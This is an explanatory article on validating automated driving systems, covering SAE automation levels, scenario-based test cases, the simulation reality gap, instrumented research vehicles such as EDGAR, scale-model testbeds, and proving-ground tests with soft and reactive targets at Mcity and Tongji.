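# Full-scale test vehicles for automated driving: what proving-ground tests add to simulation and what they can validate

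## Automated driving and the three places it is tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions, without a person supervising. Developers test these systems in three places. In simulation, the driving software runs against a computer model of a car and its surroundings. On a proving ground, a closed site with roads built for testing vehicles, a real car drives through situations that engineers have staged. On public roads, the same car meets ordinary traffic. Tests with real cars are slower and more expensive than simulated ones, but proving grounds are still needed because simulators get some things wrong and some manoeuvres are too dangerous to try for the first time in public traffic.

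### Driver assistance and automated driving

Driver assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver stays responsible. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* uses attention to distinguish driver assistance from automated driving: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the international engineering association SAE, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a distance to the car ahead. At Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on, and only these levels count as automated driving. At Level 3 a person must still be ready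 to take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system must work without a person ready to take over, but only under conditions set by its makers, such as a driverless taxi that serves one part of a city. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

Levels on the scale apply to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 while it parks itself. The level depends on the role the design gives the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. A driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it steps in only for a moment.

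The most important difference between levels for testing is who deals with a failure. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which the international standards body ISO publishes jointly with SAE, gives examples. When a lane camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature, the feature switches off and the driver must steer at once. When a radar sensor fails at Level 3, the system requests a takeover and keeps driving at lower speed for several seconds while the person gets ready. When a Level 4 city vehicle has a comparable fault, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. The standard calls this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. A tester of a Level 2 feature may therefore assume that a driver will catch its mistakes, but a test of a Level 4 system must also cover how the system catches its own.

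### From sensor to tyre

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling on a motorway at 108 km/h when a slower car in the next lane moves in ahead of it. This everyday event, which engineers call a cut-in, exercises every part of the system.

*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, divides the work of an automated driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning. Perception identifies objects in that data, for example by recognising that a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser points are the same car, 20 metres ahead and moving left to right. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how neural networks do most of this work, with algorithms that combine readings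 from several sensors.

Localisation estimates the position of the system's own car, often by matching laser points against a detailed stored map. Tang and colleagues count it as part of perception, while other engineers list it separately. In the cut-in, a sideways error of one metre can make the system place the other car in the wrong lane.

The planning software then predicts where the other car will go, chooses a response (brake or change lanes), and computes a path and speed. The control software converts this plan into steering and braking commands and sends them to the car's electronic control units. Brake pressure then builds, the tyres grip or slip, and the nose of the car dips, tilting the cameras. Because the next sensor readings come from a car that has moved, the process is a loop, and an error in one step can affect the others.

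Some newer systems replace several or all of these stages with a single neural network that maps sensor data to driving commands. This "end-to-end" design gives testers fewer intermediate results to check, so they rely more on watching what the car does.

Each link also takes time. Say the other car is doing 72 km/h. The gap is then closing at 10 metres per second. If the two cars are *d* metres apart, the closing speed is *v*, and *t* seconds pass before the brakes bite, the steady braking needed to avoid contact is

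*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − *vt*)).

A car closing at 10 m/s on another car 20 metres ahead must brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a collision if its brakes respond after half a second. This is firm but ordinary braking. A delay of one second raises the figure to 5 m/s², and a delay of one and a half seconds raises it to 10 m/s², which is about the limit for a good car on dry asphalt and impossible on a wet road. These figures assume that the other car holds its speed and that braking is constant, so real cases are more complicated. An extra half second of delay, spread over cameras, computers and brake hydraulics, can be enough to cause a crash.

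### Scenarios, test cases and the operational design domain

"A car cuts in ahead" is too vague to test. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces the vocabulary for making it precise to PEGASUS, a German research project. Engineers start with a functional scenario, which is a description in ordinary language. They then list the quantities that can vary and give each a range, which produces a logical scenario. For the cut-in, these quantities might be the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them when one crosses the lane line, the duration of the lane change and the grip of the road. Fixing every quantity at one value gives a concrete scenario. Used alone, "scenario" means a logical scenario.

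A test case fixes a scenario's values and adds a way to judge the outcome. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines it as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) also requires an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, expected results and the test platform. Because the platform is part of the test case, one cut-in can yield a test case for a simulator and another for a track. In a cut-in test case, the automated car might be travelling at 108 km/h on a dry road when a car at 72 km/h moves into its lane 20 metres ahead, taking three seconds to change lanes. The automated car passes if it touches nothing, stays in its lane and never brakes harder than 6 m/s², a limit meant to protect whoever is driving behind.

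Ten values for each of the five quantities give 100,000 test cases from this one scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the number of cases has no upper limit when the ranges are continuous.

The operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive, limits the ranges. If the motorway system's domain is divided highways up to 110 km/h without snow, the example above lies just inside it. The same cut-in on a snowy road lies outside, so the tester checks whether the system detected that it had left its domain and whether it handed over or stopped safely. NHTSA treats that check as part of perception. A narrow domain requires less testing but supports a narrower claim.

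### What is real in each setting

NHTSA describes testing as an iterative process in which developers continue simulation and track tests after road tests have begun.

**Simulation.** In the common software-in-the-loop arrangement, the driving software is real and everything around it is modelled, including the road, the traffic, the sensor readings, the brakes and the tyres. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) splits a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario (the road and the weather), the other road users, perception, localisation, the car's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. The split is useful because "simulated" can mean different things. Some simulators reproduce the flow of traffic but not what a camera would register. Others generate detailed sensor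 data but often move the surrounding cars along preplanned paths, as *Simulation to Reality* (Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) notes.

In simulation, the engineer sets every condition and can repeat a run at will, though some simulators give slightly different results from identical inputs. The main attraction is that the system can fail cheaply, because only modelled cars collide. The software logs the collision and the next run starts.

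On a proving ground, the car, its sensors, its computers and the road surface are all real, as is the weather, which engineers can't control. The other road users are staged. Soft targets often replace them. These are dummy cars, pedestrians or cyclists that a test car can hit without serious damage, usually mounted on a low robotic platform. Manahan and Forkenbrock (2020), in *Exploring the Practical Limits of Multi-Actor Test Track Evaluations*, recall that rear-end crashes were the initial focus and that early targets suited only tests along the lane. A cut-in needs a target that also moves sideways on cue.

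On a proving ground, engineers control the layout, speeds and timing, within the accuracy of their equipment, but not the sun, wind or tyre temperature. Two runs of a test case are therefore never quite the same. If the system fails and the car hits the dummy, the team inspects the damage, reassembles the dummy and repeats the test.

On public roads, everything is real, and the developer chooses little beyond the route, the time and the software version. The developer cannot arrange for another car to cut in at 20 metres, for example. A system failure can endanger other road users, so a trained safety driver usually sits ready to take over in the earlier stages. According to NHTSA, early road tests check whether the performance seen in simulation and on the track holds up, and later ones build statistical confidence within the operational design domain. A takeover protects people, but it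 prevents the test from showing how the system would have responded.

Road testing is also slow, because a car must cover long uneventful distances between critical moments. Demonstrating a human-level fatality rate on the road would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Tests can also combine settings, as in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, where a real car drives among simulated traffic.

### The reality gap

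The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. It can arise anywhere in the loop, such as in how a wet road appears in a camera image, how a human driver changes lanes, or how fast brake pressure builds. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can spoil a test result.

A simulator that makes a test easier than it would be in reality gives false confidence. In the cut-in test case with its 20-metre gap, suppose the simulated car's brakes take effect one second after the cut-in. The car then has to brake at 5 m/s², which is within the limit of 6 m/s², and it passes. If the real car's brakes take 1.3 seconds to take effect, it has to brake at just over 7 m/s² and fails the test it passed in simulation.

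A simulator that makes collisions harder to avoid than they really are gives false alarms. If its tyres have too little grip and the simulated car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a dry road, the simulation will show a collision that the real car would have avoided. Engineers then look for a defect that does not exist. They may even try to fix it by making the car brake earlier and harder, so that it brakes for harmless lane changes and surprises the driver behind.

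False confidence is the more dangerous error because the system can reach the road with its faults undetected. False alarms also do harm over time, since a team that has investigated several crashes that turned out not to be real has good reason to dismiss the next report, which may be genuine.

Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulator is fit for testing. Simulated road markings can look wrong to a person without changing the software's decision, while a timing error that doesn't show in the images can turn a pass into a fail. UN rules on automated driving require virtual tools to meet credibility criteria of their own (UN News, 2026).

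### One cut-in, three settings

A developer with the motorway system would probably start by running all 100,000 cut-ins in simulation. Most are easy, but some are impossible to handle because no car could stop in the space available. The useful result is the boundary between the two. For a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a one-second delay and the 6 m/s² limit, the formula gives a smallest manageable gap of 18.3 metres.

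A team can't drive 100,000 cases on a track and doesn't need to. It picks a few near the border between pass and fail, where a small error in the model would change the result, and perhaps a few easy ones to check that nothing is badly wrong. The engineers measure the delay on the track as 1.3 seconds. When they put this figure into the simulator and rerun the whole set, the smallest manageable gap rises to 21.3 metres. The simulator had wrongly passed every case with a gap between the old figure and the new one. A few real runs are enough to correct all of these results, provided that the delay is much the same across those cases, and a delay measured on a sunny afternoon may not hold for a dark car at dusk.

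Road driving can reveal cut-ins that nobody had thought to describe, and that simulation and track tests would therefore miss. A driver may start to move across, hesitate and swing back, a van may pull in with a trailer that the software takes for a separate vehicle, or two cars may enter the same gap from opposite sides. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can extract concrete scenarios from recordings of such drives and either assign them to an existing logical scenario or create a new one. The hesitating driver then becomes a scenario with its own parameter ranges. The simulator can run thousands of variations of it, and a soft target can reproduce it on the track at a gap too dangerous to attempt on a motorway.

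## What a full-scale test vehicle consists of

Engineers test full-size production cars and research cars, which give them different levels of access. A black-box test uses a production car as sold to customers, so testers can see how it moves but not what its software perceived or planned. A research car lets its team read the raw sensor data, replace the driving software and send their own commands to the steering and brakes.

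If a production car hits the dummy car in a cut-in test, the testers know when it began to brake and how hard, but not whether its cameras missed the dummy or its planning software reacted too late. With an open car, they can usually find this out from the logs. The advantage of testing a production car as a black box is that the result applies to a car people drive.

### Instruments for a closed car

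A black-box test needs few instruments, and none of them has to connect to the driving system. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), which compares simple motion models with a real car, used equipment that would work for such a test. A combined satellite and inertial unit, accurate to about a centimetre, sat behind the front seats of a 2011 Nissan Leaf, with two antennas on the roof. A data logger plugged into the diagnostic port, the socket that garages use, recorded signals such as the steering wheel angle.

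The two devices kept separate records. To line them up, the researchers had the positioning unit send its speed and heading to the logger as well, and afterwards shifted the two copies of these signals until they matched. With two cars closing at 10 m/s, a timing error of 0.1 seconds between the records makes the measured gap wrong by a metre.

### An open research car, part by part

EDGAR is a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich. Karle, Betz and colleagues (*EDGAR*, 2023) built it from a Volkswagen Multivan, a hybrid van whose electrical system can supply about 1.5 kW to the added equipment.

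The EDGAR van has ten cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones that can pick up sirens. Two rotating lidars cover the surroundings and detect dark surfaces out to 45 metres. The other two face forward and back and reach 250 metres, a distance the van covers in about eight seconds at 108 km/h. The radars measure the speed of other vehicles to within 0.1 km/h and work well in bad weather. The van's height made the sensors hard to place, because positions with a long view tend to leave blind spots beside the doors. The team compared lidar layouts in a simulator before choosing one, and some blind spots remain.

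**Computers and clock.** Two computers with different processor designs sit on the same network, so the team can compare how fast each runs the driving software, which builds on the open-source system Autoware. A master clock sends the time to the sensors and computers, but EDGAR's cameras and lidars can still take their readings up to 25 milliseconds apart. In that time, the van travels 20 centimetres at 30 km/h and would travel 75 centimetres at 108 km/h.

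**Drive-by-wire control.** The computers send commands over CAN, the standard network inside cars, to a gateway that passes them to the van's own steering, throttle, brakes, gearbox and indicators. The Multivan suited this because its driver assistance features already had safety-certified electronic interfaces to these parts. Other teams buy a conversion, such as the commercial drive-by-wire kit on the Lexus in *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025).

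EDGAR runs in four modes. In one, the added equipment has no power and the van drives like any other. In another, the sensors and computers run but cannot control the actuators, so the software can compute what it would do while a person drives. The public-road mode limits speed, acceleration, braking and steering rate. The test-area mode removes the software limits on acceleration and braking and allows speeds up to 130 km/h. An emergency swerve that succeeds on a track in test-area mode may therefore be impossible in public-road mode.

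**Satellite positioning and inertial unit.** Ordinary satellite positioning is not accurate enough to judge a lane change. *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* (Bhadani, Sprinkle and Bunting, 2018) reports an accuracy of 1.5 metres for a converted Ford Escape, or 0.4 metres with the best corrections available without the team's own base station. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) uses a fixed receiver at a known location, which measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the car. RTK reduces EDGAR's average error to 2 centimetres. Two antennas let the system determine which way the van is pointing even when it is parked. If the satellite signal drops out, an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks the van's motion for long enough to stop safely.

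The same unit often supplies the car's position to some of the driving software and also records the experiment, as on the Volkswagen Passat in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). A positioning error then affects both the driving and the log, which can show the car in the middle of its lane when it was not. Ground truth, an independent and more accurate record of the car's motion, requires a second unit or some outside measurement.

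**Data logger.** EDGAR's main computer records to removable drives that hold 8 terabytes in total. The database stores each ride with the map and sensor calibration used for it, and people in the van can label scenes as they happen. Klüner and colleagues recommend recording enough data to analyse a run afterwards without repeating it, since a repeat may be dangerous or too expensive.

The safety driver in the EDGAR test vehicle can override the steering, brakes and accelerator by hand. Rules on how the driver may intervene also affect the data. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), which tests a full-size off-road vehicle, allows the driver only to take over completely, which ends the trial and is logged as a takeover. If the driver could nudge the wheel and let the run continue, a failure might look like a success.

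An emergency stop covers cases the driver can't handle. Bhadani and colleagues' Ford has a wireless one with separate commands for pausing and stopping. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes two ways to stop a small ride-on research vehicle. The experimenter holds a trigger that cuts the power when released, and a software stop brings the vehicle to rest more gently if the electronics still work. Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a car at motorway speed, because the car needs working brakes and steering to stop safely.

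### EDGAR's digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular vehicle or site, built from measurements of it. EDGAR's twin has three parts, which model how the van moves, what its sensors detect and how data travels through its network. The network part was still at an early stage in 2023, and the team had not validated it.

To build the motion model, Karle and colleagues measured the van's mass and centre of gravity, then drove it in circles with the steering wheel held at fixed angles, at speeds from 5 to 130 km/h. They adjusted the remaining values by hand to bring the model's motion close to the van's. They then tested the model on a 20-second drive in which the van sped up while holding a steady turn. The model received the van's starting state and its steering and acceleration inputs, but no corrections during the drive. Its speed was off by 1.15 m/s (root mean square)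 and its turning rate by about 5% on average, and its position drifted away from the van's.

The drift would have less time to build up over the few seconds of a cut-in. But the check used the same kind of manoeuvre as the tuning, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would predict hard braking or a sudden swerve.

The twin also feeds a test bench with the same models of computer, network switch and clock as the van. The driving software runs on this hardware while a server simulates the road and the sensors. This reveals processing delays that might not appear on a faster office computer.

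### How a change can undo earlier results

A track result holds for one configuration of the car. If someone refits a roof sensor one degree out of line, an object 50 metres away appears 87 centimetres to the side, nearly enough to place it in the wrong lane. Calibration reduces such errors but never removes them completely. When Karle and colleagues projected lidar points onto EDGAR's camera images, the points missed a pole at the edge of the picture by 2.9% of the image width with the van parked, 5.2% at 30 km/h and 6.8% at 50 km/h. The error grew with speed because the two sensors did not record at the same moment. A team that checked calibration only with the van parked would miss more than half of the error at 50 km/h, and a team that replaces a camera has to repeat both the calibration and the checks.

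Software changes matter as much. A new neural network that recognises cars more reliably but takes 0.2 seconds longer may fail a cut-in test that the old one passed. Tyres and load also matter. The values in EDGAR's motion model come from one set of summer tyres, at 23 °C, with a driver and no passengers. Four passengers would add roughly 300 kilograms to a 2,520-kilogram van.

Some changes to the vehicle require repeating only some of the tests. A new camera doesn't affect a measurement of brake delay, but it casts doubt on any result that depended on perception. New brake software casts doubt on the measured brake delay but not on perception results. If the car is a black box, testers can't tell which results still hold, because they don't know what an update changed. Manufacturers can also update cars remotely, so testers need to record the software version with each result.

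### Thirteen platforms, mostly one car each

Klüner and colleagues searched the research literature on connected and automated vehicles, which exchange data with other road users. They found 54 testbeds with small-scale cars but only 13 full-scale platforms, including several trucks. They sorted the platforms by purpose and by the software that links the computers to the vehicle.

| Main purpose | Platforms | Software |
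|---|---|---|
| Motion planning | 4 | 3 direct-to-vehicle, 1 ROS 2 |
| Vehicle control | 4 | 2 direct-to-vehicle, 2 MATLAB real-time |
| Complete driving platform | 3 | 3 ROS |
| Validation | 1 | ROS |
| Communication between vehicles | 1 | Direct-to-vehicle |

In the direct-to-vehicle design, one program on one computer exchanges messages with the car's own network. This design is simple and quick and suits a team that wants to try a single idea. ROS and its successor ROS 2 are open-source frameworks that divide the software into many cooperating programs, which can run on several computers. EDGAR and the complete platforms use them. MATLAB's real-time tools run a controller at fixed time steps on dedicated hardware. They suit experiments where timing is critical, but researchers rarely run a whole driving system on them.

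Twelve of the 13 platforms have a single vehicle. The other has four, for research on platooning, in which vehicles follow one another closely in a convoy. Klüner and colleagues suggest cost as the likely reason most have only one, which is plausible because every extra open car needs its own sensors, computers, positioning unit and safety driver. Many tests also don't need a second open car, because a soft target can stand in for the other vehicle. The count leaves out most of the industry, which does more full-scale testing than universities do and has less reason to publish its designs.

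### Why size matters

Small cars save money, but a car at one-tenth size does not behave like a full-size car at one-tenth speed, because gravity does not shrink with the car. If the tyres also grip equally well, both cars can brake at up to about 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, so they move alike only if all their accelerations are equal.

Let every length shrink by a factor *λ* and every time by a factor *τ*. Acceleration is length divided by time squared, so equal accelerations require

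*λ* / *τ*² = 1, and therefore *τ* = √*λ*.

Speed is length divided by time, so it shrinks by *λ* / √*λ* = √*λ*, the same factor as time. *Scaling properties of granular materials* derives the same rule for time and notes that the friction coefficient has to stay the same. At one-tenth length, times and speeds both shrink by √10, about 3.16, so a car at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) corresponds to a small one at about 4.2 m/s. The full-size car needs a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² on a bend with a radius of 30 metres, and the small car needs the same on a bend with a radius of 3 metres.

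The computer's delay does not shrink with the car, so a delay of 0.1 seconds on a one-tenth-size car counts as about 0.32 seconds at full size. In the cut-in with a 20-metre gap, a closing speed of 10 m/s and half a second of delay, the full-size car had to brake at 3.3 m/s². At one-tenth size, the gap is 2 metres and the closing speed 3.16 m/s. If the software still takes half a second, the small car must brake at nearly 12 m/s². Its tyres cannot deliver that, so it crashes in a case that the full-size car handles with ordinary braking. For a fair comparison, the small car's delay would have to be 0.16 seconds.

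Tyres cause another problem. Brennan and Alleyne (1999), in *A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control*, ran small cars on a treadmill and compared their steering response with that of full-size cars, using ratios without units, such as the tyres' sideways stiffness relative to the car's mass, speed and length. With added weights, one small car responded at 3 m/s much as the average of four mid-size cars would at 23.8 m/s. The speeds differ by a factor of about eight, whereas the gravity rule gives about three for a car of that size. The two rules agree only if tyre stiffness shrinks in proportion to the car's weight, and on this car it did not. The match therefore holds for gentle steering but not for skidding, and the experiment did not cover roll or pitch.

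In *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tuned a racing controller on a simulated car 6 centimetres long, then used it without retuning to drive a simulated 4-metre car around an enlarged track. The controller's internal model was identical to the simulator's, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the controller would perform with real tyres. The team warns that exact similarity is hard to achieve in practice.

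### What small cars still test well

Scale-model cars work best for testing how vehicles coordinate, where tyre grip hardly matters. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, built cars at one-fifteenth scale for $1,507 each and sent five at once through a junction without traffic lights. A roadside computer set their speeds, and in a further trial it made four automated cars give way to one driven by a person. The top speed of 0.5 m/s corresponds to about 7 km/h at full size, so the tyres were never near their limit. The trials tested the order of crossing, the radio messages and the computing time, none of which depends much on the car's size.

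Controllers and safety rules are also well suited to small-scale testing. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, used a one-tenth-scale car in a lab space of 7 by 3 metres to check that it stopped for red lights and pedestrians. Mistakes do little damage at this size. The one-twelfth-scale car in *NeoRacer* (2026) reaches 6 m/s in a classroom, equivalent to about 75 km/h for a full-size car. It has foam bumpers, and an instructor can take control by radio.

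Klüner and colleagues recommend small cars for planning, control, racing and platooning, and full-size trials only for mature software. Perception is harder to transfer from small cars to full-size ones. Bae's cars got their positions from an on-site motion-capture system, and Zhang's set-up had no camera-based perception. Sensor errors also don't shrink with the car, so a 2-centimetre lidar error on a one-tenth-scale car is equivalent to 20 centimetres at full size.

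## How a proving-ground test is run

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested whether a Tesla Model 3 would stop for a child walking into the road where there is no crossing. They ran the test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground in Ann Arbor, using a small robotic platform to carry a child dummy into the car's path. The Tesla ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which is driver assistance despite its name because a person must supervise it. A black-box test works the same way for such a system as for an automated driving system.

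### Choosing the numbers

The testers could not set the Tesla's speed, so they let it drive an empty stretch of the test road and measured the speed it settled at, 8.94 m/s (20 mph). The two quantities left to choose were the distance between the car and the child when the child starts to cross, and the child's walking speed.

Liu and colleagues rate each combination by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. For a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, a case is low-risk if the required braking is between 0.33 and 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 3.78 m/s² and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s², which they take as the limit of the tyres on a dry road. The lower boundaries come from recordings of human drivers, in which about one in ten drivers braked harder than 1.96 m/s² and one in a hundred harder than 3.78 m/s². They exclude cases below the range as too easy and those above it as impossible.

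With no delay, the braking formula from the cut-in example reduces to *v*²/(2*d*). To stop in time, the Tesla must then brake at 2.7 m/s² (medium risk) for a child who steps out 15 metres ahead and at 5 m/s² (high risk) for a child 8 metres ahead. With half a second of delay, it must brake at 3.8 m/s² in the first case and at more than 11 m/s² in the second, which is beyond any ordinary car. Some cases that count as feasible may therefore be impossible for a real system, unless the child clears the road first.

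Whether a system passes a scenario can depend on which test cases are chosen. Liu's team also ran the open-source system Autoware through 14 simulated scenarios, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round of the same exercise. Autoware passed six scenarios in each round, but four of the 14 verdicts changed, two in each direction. In the cut-in scenario, it failed 14 of 46 cases in the first round and none of 36 in the second. The team had redrawn several of the case sets between rounds, though that may not be the only reason for the changes.

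### Placing and triggering the target

At Mcity, the child dummy stands on a platform low enough for a car to drive over. The platform carries an RTK satellite receiver, and the testers fix another to the car. An RTK base station sends the car's position and speed to the platform.

An engineer starts the run from a control panel while the car drives itself up the road. The platform adjusts its movement until the distance and speeds match the test case, which then begins. From then on, the child dummy moves at a constant speed, whatever the car does. The car receives nothing from the test equipment and has to detect the dummy with its own sensors.

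The trigger that releases the dummy has to follow the car's actual speed. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) makes this point about a test from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, in which a child dummy moves at 5 km/h out from behind a large parked vehicle. If the timing is wrong, there may be no collision for the car to avoid. For example, if the dummy is meant to meet the middle of a bumper 1.8 metres wide but starts one second early, it will be 1.4 metres past the middle when the car arrives, and even a car that never braked would pass.

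### Checking and scoring the run

The software logs the position, speed and heading of the car and the platform. The testers then compare the start of the run with the plan. If the dummy started at 14 metres instead of 15, the braking demand rises by 7%. If the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s instead of 8.94 m/s, it rises by 13%, because braking demand grows with the square of speed. Teams set limits on such errors beforehand (official test protocols publish theirs) and discard runs that exceed them.

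The limits should apply only to what happened before the car could respond. A team that discards runs in which the car left its lane may lose the failures it was looking for. Cautious driving is harder to handle. In the Mcity scenario, the child walks along the roadside before turning into the road, and a careful system might slow down when it detects the child there. The run then never reaches its planned starting conditions, and the testers must decide whether to discard it or count it as good driving.

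Liu and colleagues' method requires three runs of each case. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the scenario. They grade runs without a collision mainly by how close the two road users came. One measure is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the first road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the second one entering it. They class the car's behaviour as aggressive if PET is below 1 second, normal at 1.5 to 2 seconds, and ultra-conservative at 5 seconds or more. They combine PET with measures such as the smallest distance between the two road users, and the worst result sets the grade.

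The grades give more detail about the vehicle's behavior than a pass does. Autoware passed the simulated scenario with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but in 140 of 150 runs it entered the crossing area at least two seconds after the pedestrian had left, which would annoy the drivers behind. In six runs it entered less than a second after.

### What the sensors detect

Cameras, radar and lidar respond to different properties of an object, so a soft target has to imitate all of these properties and still do little harm when a car hits it. Euro NCAP's *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (2018) describes a dummy white hatchback that is 4.02 metres long, weighs about 110 kilograms and can take impacts at up to 120 km/h.

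For cameras, the dummy has printed windows, lights and wheels. For lidar, the specification sets how much near-infrared light each surface must reflect, such as more than 70% for the white panels and less than 10% for the black part of the rear bumper. These limits apply only to wavelengths of 850 to 910 nanometres, so they don't cover lidars that use light of about 1,550 nanometres.

For radar, the relevant property is the radar cross-section, which expresses the strength of an object's reflection as an area. Euro NCAP gives a curve of radar cross-section against distance, with a tolerance of 6 decibels either way. Six decibels is a factor of four, so one acceptable dummy can reflect about 16 times as strongly as another. The curve also applies only to a radar directly behind the dummy, whereas a car that cuts in exposes its side to the radar first.

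Developers needed several attempts to make a test target reflect radar like a real car. *3D Car Target for Future Vehicle Testing* (Grover, Avery and Silberling) describes how car makers and their suppliers compared prototypes with a real Ford Fiesta at workshops in 2015 and 2016. A real car reflects radar most strongly from the back of its body, but one prototype also produced strong reflections from its interior. The radar software interpreted these as a queue of cars, spaced too closely to be real. The developers closed off the interior with reflective material at the front and rear and put absorbing material along the sides. Industry representatives approved the result by judgement, without setting a numerical limit on how much it could differ from the Fiesta.

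The ISO 19206 series turned such work into international standards. ISO (2018) covers dummies of a car's rear end, ISO (2021) covers whole cars, and another part covers pedestrians. The whole-car standard covers the dummy's optical, radar and thermal properties and the platform's motion. It describes only small cars, so a pass is weaker evidence of how a vehicle will respond to pick-ups, which are common in the United States and Australia. Grover and colleagues add that the platform fills the space under the body, where a real car has a gap and a shadow.

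*CarlaNCAP* (2025), which argues for simulated tests, notes that human dummies often move unrealistically. A car's ability to recognise a dummy can also depend on its training. *Zeus* (2020) describes a car that won a student competition after its team had trained it on an adult dummy. The car detected a child-sized dummy only within 15 metres, although it detected another pedestrian at over 40 metres. At the Tesla's speed, a car covers 15 metres in 1.7 seconds.

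Training can also make the test too easy. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency for AV perception* (2024) reports on perception networks trained with about 50,000 additional artificial scenes, which show Euro NCAP's dummies in 21 of its scenarios. A network trained this way may recognise the dummy more reliably than it recognises a child.

### Ten passes at Mcity

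Liu and colleagues tested the Tesla on five cases each of two scenarios, the child crossing and a dummy car turning left across its path at a junction. Each scenario included at least one case at every risk level, and the Tesla passed all ten cases. In the illustrated examples, it stopped and let the other road user go first.

The result does rule out a very poor system. In simulation, Autoware collided in 56% of runs in the left-turn scenario and 79% in the child scenario, even at only 5 m/s. A system with those collision rates would have had about a 2% chance of completing five left-turn cases without a collision, and almost no chance of doing the same in the child scenario.

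Ten passes do much less to rule out an occasional failure. When Autoware turned left across oncoming traffic in simulation, it collided in 2.56% of runs. A system with that failure rate would pass ten independent cases in a row 77% of the time. The track test does show, as Liu and colleagues say, that an outside body can test a commercial car without the maker's help. To test in busier traffic, they surrounded a different vehicle with virtual cars.

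The ten passes reported in the 2025 paper were also on version 12.5.5, which Tesla has since replaced, so they don't show that newer versions would pass.

### Targets that react to the car

A real driver turning across another car's path reacts to that car by speeding up, hesitating or giving way. The Mcity dummies don't react once the test case has begun. If the car being tested brakes early, the dummy continues at the same speed, the gap widens and the conflict disappears. A developer can also tune a car to do well against a target that always behaves the same way.

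*Real-world Troublemaker* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a Tongji University test site in Shanghai in which targets respond to the car under test. A unit in the car sends the car's position and speed to a control centre, which computes a path for the target and sends it over a dedicated 5G network. The target, a car-shaped shell on a motorised chassis, reports back 20 times a second. This is frequent enough at junction speeds, but a car at 108 km/h travels 1.5 metres between reports.

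The control software treats the encounter as a game in which the target moves first. For each action the target could take, the software predicts how the car would respond, assuming the car is programmed to keep a safe distance, drive smoothly and stay on its route. It then chooses the action with the best score, which weights danger at 0.7, smooth driving at 0.2 and keeping to the route at 0.1. The last two terms stop the target from driving into the car. The software ends the game after ten seconds, because two vehicles that both give way could wait forever.

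Danger depends on PET, which Zhang and colleagues define as the difference between the times at which the two vehicles reach the point where their paths cross. Call this gap *ψ*, and let it be positive when the turning car gets there first and negative when it gives way. The risk is then

*h*(*ψ*) = (*ψ* + *m*)(*n* − *ψ*) / (*mn*),

where *m* and *n* are the gaps beyond which the crossing counts as safe. The risk is 1 when both vehicles would arrive together and falls to 0 at either limit. (The paper prints two of the terms with the opposite sign, which would make risk grow with the gap. The form above fits the values it reports.) The software multiplies this risk by how often human drivers leave such a gap, so that the target favours conflicts that occur in real traffic.

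Zhang and colleagues tried the system in one scenario, in which their automated car turned left while the target came straight on. For comparison, they also used the site's usual method, in which the target set off at a constant 3 m/s when the two vehicles were 4.5 to 5.5 seconds from the crossing point. They made at least 30 valid runs with each method.

The researchers compared the smallest PET in each run with the value the case called for. The average error was 2.1 seconds with the preset target and 0.73 seconds with the reactive one, which is the reported 65.2% gain in reproduction accuracy. The reactive target did better because it can correct for a car that brakes early or late. But an error of 0.73 seconds is still large when half a second separates one of Mcity's grades from the next.

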